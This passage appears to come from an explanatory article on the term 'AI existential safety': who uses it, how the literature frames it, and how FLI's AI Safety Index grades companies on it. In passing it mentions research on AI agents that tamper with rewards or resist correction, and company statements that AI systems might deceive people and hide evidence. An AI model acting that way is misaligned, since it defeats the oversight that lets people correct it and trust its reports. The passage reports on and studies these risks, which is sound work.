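Membership has practical benefits. According to the membership page, faculty members can get funding for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers through FLI's fellowships. In 2025, all members could apply for up to $3,000 a year to visit one another or attend events on AI existential safety if they had no other travel money. Members also receive invitations to conferences.

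FLI tells fellowship applicants to use the directory to find a mentor, so a profile is partly a way for a professor to attract students who may bring their own funding. This matters most to people building a research group, and FLI lists 28 of the 64 as assistant professors. A professor who never uses the words "existential safety" could therefore still have good reason to fill in the form.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because FLI has awarded only 19 fellowships and $3,000 is a modest sum. Members also have to let FLI publish their names beside a phrase that some colleagues may associate with science fiction.

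FLI hopes that this visibility will "embolden new talent", and 64 academics evidently found the association acceptable. FLI has closed the fellowships to new applicants, so any further growth in the list would be better evidence of interest in the subject itself.

The list also leaves out some academics who worry about existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, isn't among the 64, but *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him as saying that digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many academics worry about existential risk, as well as of how many like the term.

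### A history written under the new name

The clearest academic use of the term is in the 2023 chapter by John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone. They credit Critch's 2020 forum post for their definition of AI existential safety and cite ARCHES when they define alignment. Burden was on FLI's list of other researchers by April 2024.

They divide the field's history into three periods. Until about 2000, the field consisted mostly of speculation. In 1965, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to reason more formally about what a machine would do if it consistently pursued a goal. After 2014, the success of deep learning and the publicity around Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought in more people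 and money. Researchers then did more experiments and questioned the earlier assumptions, such as the idea that AI would improve in a sudden leap.

Burden and colleagues conclude that "a formalised academic discipline" has emerged, but their own references suggest that it was still young. Much of their discussion of recent arguments relies on forum posts, blogs, reports from research institutes and a podcast. Of the works cited in roughly the first 50 footnotes, only Critch's post and ARCHES have "existential safety" in the title. To write a history of AI existential safety, Burden and colleagues had to collect work that other people had published under other labels.

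They took over Critch's definition without taking over his priorities. He had warned against treating alignment as the whole problem, but they describe much of the field's development as an attempt to understand alignment. The four research directions they explain are also mostly about supervising or understanding individual systems:

- Iterated amplification divides a task that is too hard for people to check into smaller tasks that they can check, and trains AI systems on those.
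- In debate, two language models argue in front of a human judge, who may be able to tell which is right without being able to answer the question alone.
- Interpretability examines what happens inside a neural network.
- Embedded agency is MIRI's attempt to describe mathematically how an AI system relates to the world it is part of.

The chapter covers other dangers more briefly, including deliberate misuse, nuclear instability and a decline in people's ability to reason together. A reader could still conclude that "AI existential safety" was a new name for alignment research, the confusion Critch had hoped to end.

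Burden and colleagues estimated that "only hundreds of people" were working on AI existential safety. They don't explain how they arrived at the figure. It is plausible compared with FLI's list, which had 84 names in 2024, but it covers anyone working on the subject, whether or not they use the term.

### Counting papers

Nobody appears to have published a yearly comparison of how many papers use "existential safety", "AI alignment" and "AI safety". Anyone with access to a large research index could make one by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for the three exact phrases on the same day and counting the results by year.

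Such a count would measure vocabulary, which is only loosely related to concern about extinction. It would miss papers that use "x-safety" or "existential risk", and papers written with extinction in mind but about a smaller problem. A search for "AI alignment" would include work on making chatbots follow instructions. The count would also depend heavily on the index used, because Critch published his definition on a forum and ARCHES came out as a preprint, and many indexes of peer-reviewed research exclude both forum posts and preprints.

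Without that count, this section relies on individual cases, which mostly favor "AI safety". Häggström is on FLI's faculty list and recommends the chapter by Burden and colleagues as an introduction to existential risk from AI. But in his own essay he calls the field "AI safety" and says that its main characteristic is its focus on existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also use the shorter name in *What Is AI Safety?*, though they want it to cover every kind of harm.

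Governments and international bodies have usually preferred the shorter name "AI safety" too, as in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI's risks. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger points to the report's index as a sign that the phrase covers more than existential risk.

### What researchers call themselves

Krueger also gives the most direct evidence of how researchers describe themselves. He was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. His fellow research director, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher".

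This is one anecdote about one person, told by Krueger, who helped introduce the term and doesn't report Gal's reasons. Gal may have thought extinction unlikely, or may have worked on a wider range of problems. Gal isn't on FLI's list of 64 faculty members either. In this story the term worked as Critch wanted, because two colleagues with the same job title could see that they meant different things by "safety". The story also shows how fewer people can end up adopting a more precise name, because they can decline it and keep the broader one.

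No survey seems to have asked academics whether they would call themselves existential safety researchers. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* It found that 78% thought people who do technical work on AI should worry about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

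"Catastrophic" is a weaker word than "existential", and not knowing one technical term doesn't mean rejecting another. But if four in five experts hadn't heard of one of the field's oldest concepts, many probably hadn't heard of "AI existential safety", a name that Critch and Krueger proposed in 2020. A low number of self-described existential safety researchers would therefore be a poor measure of how many experts take the danger seriously.

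### The case for a broader field

Some academics who know the vocabulary well object to putting existential risk at the center of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that this focus may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, may lead the public to think that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and may cause people who doubt those scenarios to resist safety measures in general.

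Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that many people associate existential risk with movements such as effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Some of the reluctance to adopt "existential safety" could come from researchers who don't share those philosophies and don't want a label associated with them. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are writing about the meaning of "AI safety" and didn't test how academics react to either name.

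To find out what safety researchers publish, they searched two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a word related to a stage in a system's life, such as design or operation. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 383 papers (about 14%). To be included, a paper had to be mainly about AI, give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and have lessons beyond one narrow application.

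They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can cause a system to make errors. The second largest was about a lack of monitoring, which includes systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and the third was about systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

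Kasirzadeh (2025) summarizes the result for a wider audience in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. "A very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, though the article doesn't give a number. About two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

The search terms partly produced this result. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics for a method that copes with bad data, so the search could pick up papers whose authors had never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The requirement about motivation should have removed many of these papers, but noise and outliers still came first, and one of the four main vocabulary clusters in the papers centered on the accuracy of standard classification methods. The review shows that a broad definition of AI safety takes in a lot of research, but not that people who say "AI safety" normally mean something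 that broad.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Those are where people argued about existential safety, so the review was bound to find less of it. The search is also three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

A paper can contribute to existential safety without mentioning extinction, so counting explicit mentions gives only a minimum for the number of relevant papers. Critch and Krueger complained in 2020 that technical papers seldom discussed extinction, even when the research was relevant to it. Some of the work that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh filed under other headings, such as research on AI systems whose goals differ from people's preferences, is central to the literature on existential risk.

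### Would a separate name help?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh complain that "AI safety", a broad name, has acquired a narrow meaning. Critch had proposed "existential safety" partly to prevent that. If people consistently used his term for the largest risks, "AI safety" could cover everything else as well, and an engineer working on faulty sensors would have no reason to feel excluded.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably find this unsatisfactory. In *What Is AI Safety?* they argue that a discipline's borders affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians treat as experts. These effects grow stronger when funders, journals and conferences reinforce the borders, as FLI's directory, fellowships and travel grants do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on bias, privacy and economic harm to work more closely with researchers on catastrophes, and they want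 politicians to hear from both.

Academics who want to broaden AI safety beyond its focus on catastrophe also disagree about the field's boundaries. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would place it in the tradition of engineers who make aircraft and nuclear plants safe, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering another unfortunate restriction.

An earlier criticism was more about power than definitions. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. A separate name would make it clearer which risks such money was for, but wouldn't change who decided how to spend it.

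### Does existential risk crowd out other work?

Häggström's essay appeared before *AI Safety for Everyone* and answers a related complaint, that talk of existential risk takes attention and money away from research on present-day harms. That is true if the total is fixed, but concern about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's effects generally. If that concern brought in 15 units of new attention and existential risk took 10 of them, research on present-day harms would still gain 5.

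Häggström cites two early studies suggesting that attention to existential risk may help AI ethics. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during 2023, after two open letters had put existential risk in the news. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just come out, so the letters may not have caused the rise. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. Häggström doesn't regard either result as conclusive. The results do put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that attention to existential risk crowds out AI ethics, but they don't address Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's point that researchers may feel unwelcome.

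Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as one critic put it, money spent on it is wasted. But if machines could soon surpass humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and might have goals that conflict with ours, somebody has to work on the problem even if its name puts people off.

The disagreement is about how much priority existential risk should get. Kasirzadeh doesn't deny that it is a legitimate subject, and has written about it elsewhere. One objection is that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that aircraft inspections developed into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures.

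The comparison with aircraft works well for harms that leave people able to investigate and try again, but badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Engineers could still learn from smaller failures if these resemble the fatal one and come early enough. Kasirzadeh expects AI to change infrastructure, jobs and public debate long before it threatens human survival, which would give engineers time to learn. But Häggström points out that many experts had already cut their estimates of the time until such powerful AI arrives from decades to less than ten years.

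## Existential safety as a grade for AI companies

FLI also uses "existential safety" as one of six categories in its AI Safety Index, which gives leading AI developers a letter grade in each. The first edition appeared on 11 December 2024 and covered six companies. Its press release, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (2024), listed the category as "Existential Safety Strategy". By December 2025, FLI had shortened the name to "Existential Safety" and made strategy one of four indicators in that category.

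The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition of the index, covers nine companies. FLI describes the index as biannual, but its home page still listed the summer edition in early December 2026.

### How FLI produces the grades

FLI chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. For the summer 2026 edition, they used material available by 3 June, including company policies, research papers, interviews with executives and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

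FLI organizes this evidence into grading sheets for a volunteer panel of seven outside experts. The panel includes Krueger, one of the term's originators, and Russell. The others are the machine learning researchers Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj, the governance scholar Robert Trager, Sneha Revanur of the youth advocacy group Encode, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

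The sheets describe what each letter means, but reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. FLI converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages them to get a company's score in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Existential safety therefore makes up one-sixth of the overall score. A company with an F for existential safety and As in every other domain would average 3.33, a B+. Anthropic came first in summer 2026 with 2.66, a C+. Without the existential safety domain, it would have scored about 2.9, a B-.

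### What the domain covers

The domain concerns how prepared a company is for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human capabilities. It has four indicators:

- **Existential safety strategy:** whether the company has published a credible plan for keeping AGI or superintelligence under control, including criteria for halting development and ways to stop insiders from using it to seize political power.
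- **Internal monitoring and control:** whether the company has concrete measures to detect and prevent misaligned behavior when its own staff use its models.
- **Technical safety research:** what the company has published that could help prevent large-scale harm, such as work on interpretability.
- **Support for outside research:** whether the company gives independent safety researchers mentoring, money or special access to its models.

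The strategy indicator also covers how a company would distribute the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. ARCHES discussed the economic displacement of humans as a possible route to extinction, whereas FLI treats unemployment as a problem to plan for in its own right.

Three other domains deal with AI that already exists. "Current harms" covers how today's products behave, including safety test scores, serious incidents and military use. "Risk assessment" covers how well a company tests its current flagship model for dangerous capabilities. "Safety frameworks" covers a company's published rules about which capabilities require which safeguards.

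These domains overlap somewhat. FLI says it evaluates safety frameworks in a separate domain, but much of its evidence on existential safety strategy is about changes to those frameworks, especially weaker promises to pause. A company that weakens such a promise can therefore lose credit in both domains. FLI also puts executives' openness about catastrophic risk under information sharing.

### The grades and the reasons for them

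The table shows the existential safety grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition. The last column gives FLI's count of relevant safety publications from 2023 to May 2026, which builds on a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ | 46 |
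| OpenAI | D | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | 40 |
| Meta | F | F | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | F | 4 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0 |
| xAI | F | F | 0 |
| Z.ai | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0 |

Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry in summer 2026. The highest grade was a D+, below the C- that FLI's summary gives as the upper limit.

Reviewers ranked three companies above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers, but found that even these had "no explicit safety strategy". Meta had begun to engage with the subject but got an F. Reviewers saw little sign of engagement or a credible strategy at the other five. FLI told the Chinese companies that leaving existential safety to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

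Google DeepMind had 12 more publications than OpenAI but a lower grade, so the number of publications doesn't determine the grade. FLI doesn't give a reason for the difference, but it may be that OpenAI had described its internal monitoring in more detail. One of OpenAI's most capable models reviews the work of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning and use of tools, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Google DeepMind had promised extra safeguards if a risk assessment found them necessary.

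Reviewers also criticized the technical methods the leading companies rely on. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". This argument is incomplete, because a company that detects a dangerous tendency before release can withhold the model. But it has to be willing to do so, and FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

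Another reviewer considered alignment inadequate as a main strategy, arguing that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, happened because models were too agreeable or obedient to their users. This resembles Critch's case against relying on alignment, but the reviewer's examples are current harms, and it is unclear how relevant they are to the risk of extinction.

### From the evidence to Anthropic's D+

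FLI found no explicit strategy from Anthropic for keeping AGI aligned or under control. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2026, replaced that promise with a weaker one. Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

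Anthropic promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including sabotage by people or models. It mentioned stricter controls, such as enforcing its usage rules against its own chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry. It also acknowledged that AI systems would do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to deceive people and hide evidence.

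The other two indicators were stronger. Anthropic had the most safety publications of any company. It also runs a four-month program that funds and mentors outside researchers, and it offers others free use of its models, usually worth $1,000. But it gives deeper access to very few outsiders.

On FLI's scale, a C means a basic strategy with few technical or measurable safeguards, and a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were risking an irreversible loss of control by racing to build AI that improves itself. The average grade was between a C and a D.

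An A requires "quantitative safeguards", and FLI found no quantitative safety plan at any of the nine companies. On the winter 2025 page, Russell asked for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. He said companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or one in three. Those figures may not be annual, but they would still be far above that standard if converted to annual rates. Engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about superintelligence, so a company may currently be unable to earn an A honestly. Russell would presumably see that as a reason not to build superintelligence yet.

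### Grading a company rather than its AI

The index measures how well a company has prepared, based on its published plans, research and conduct. ARCHES, by contrast, was about whether humanity survives, and FLI's fellowships were about what a research project could achieve.

Anthropic's higher grade doesn't mean that its AI is less likely than Mistral's to cause human extinction. Anthropic may even pose the greater risk, because its models are more capable. Grades depend on a company's plan, so a company could earn an A for an excellent plan and still build a system that kills everyone if the plan failed. A company with no plan might get an F even if its models were far too weak to threaten anyone.

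In the winter 2025 edition, FLI asked all companies either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI or to make clear that they didn't intend to build it. Abandoning AGI might be the most effective thing a company could do for existential safety in Critch and Krueger's sense, but none of the four indicators explicitly rewards it. The indicators also don't cover how one company's systems might interact with another's, which was the source of danger in Critch's "production web" stories.

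The overall grade has a similar limit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, and recommends using the index to judge how companies govern themselves. Other projects test the models directly, which is closer to measuring a property of an AI system. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

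### Objections to the index

One problem with the grade is that a company may do more than it publishes. FLI acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Z.ai got an F even though it told FLI that it had an internal strategy for existential risk, kept records of all internal use of its models and monitored suspicious outputs live. The grade may be unfair to Z.ai's staff, but outsiders have no good reason to rely on a plan they can't read. Companies can fill such gaps by answering FLI's survey, but four of the nine didn't do so.

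The grades also depend heavily on who the reviewers are. FLI concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. If two of five reviewers give a company a C and three give it a D, the average is 1.4, a D+. If one of the Cs were a D, the average would be 1.2, a D. Between the last two editions, two members left the panel and Trager joined. The rise from D to D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of progress, especially since FLI reported in the same edition that both had weakened their pledges to pause.

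Another concern is that FLI campaigns on the subject it assesses. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and whether the company completed FLI's survey. Both indicators are in the information sharing domain, so they affect the overall grade but not the one for existential safety.

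Outside experts assign the grades, which is FLI's main safeguard, but FLI chooses the experts and the indicators and writes the summaries of evidence. In one summary, FLI tells reviewers that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", a judgment the reviewers should have made themselves. FLI does publish the grading sheets, so readers can look for such problems.

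FLI's stated purpose for the index has also changed in emphasis. In 2024, Tegmark said the index was "not to shame anybody", according to a magazine article quoted in the forum post *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In its summary of the 2026 edition, FLI says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards, which probably involves some embarrassment for those with bad grades.

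The biggest disagreement is over pausing. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company could be counterproductive if its competitors carried on. The panel replies that making a pause conditional on competitors encourages a race to the bottom, and wants each company to promise to pause regardless of the others. Both arguments have force, because a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead, but no company will pause if each waits for the others.

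Tegmark accepts much of Anthropic's description of the problem. In Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, he says people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding safety standards for everyone can ultimately work. If he is right, no company can provide existential safety alone, however good its grade. Governments can still use the grades to see which companies have no plan.

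### Other names for the category

"Existential safety" doesn't appear to be a standard category for assessing AI companies. FLI says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk strategy, and it describes two related projects without using the term. The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks under headings such as "risk identification" and "risk treatment". Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, evaluated what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks.

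Lawmakers and regulators also use other terms. California's SB 53 refers to "catastrophic risk" and the European Union's code of practice to "systemic risks". China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns of a loss of control that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". That wording is close to what Critch and Krueger meant by existential safety, though it also covers humanity's development.

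Journalists have used FLI's term loosely. When the winter 2025 grades came out, The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D for "existential risk", which could suggest that a low grade meant low risk. The headline of Kulp (2025), *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, called the whole report card "an existential safety index", although existential safety is only one of its six domains.
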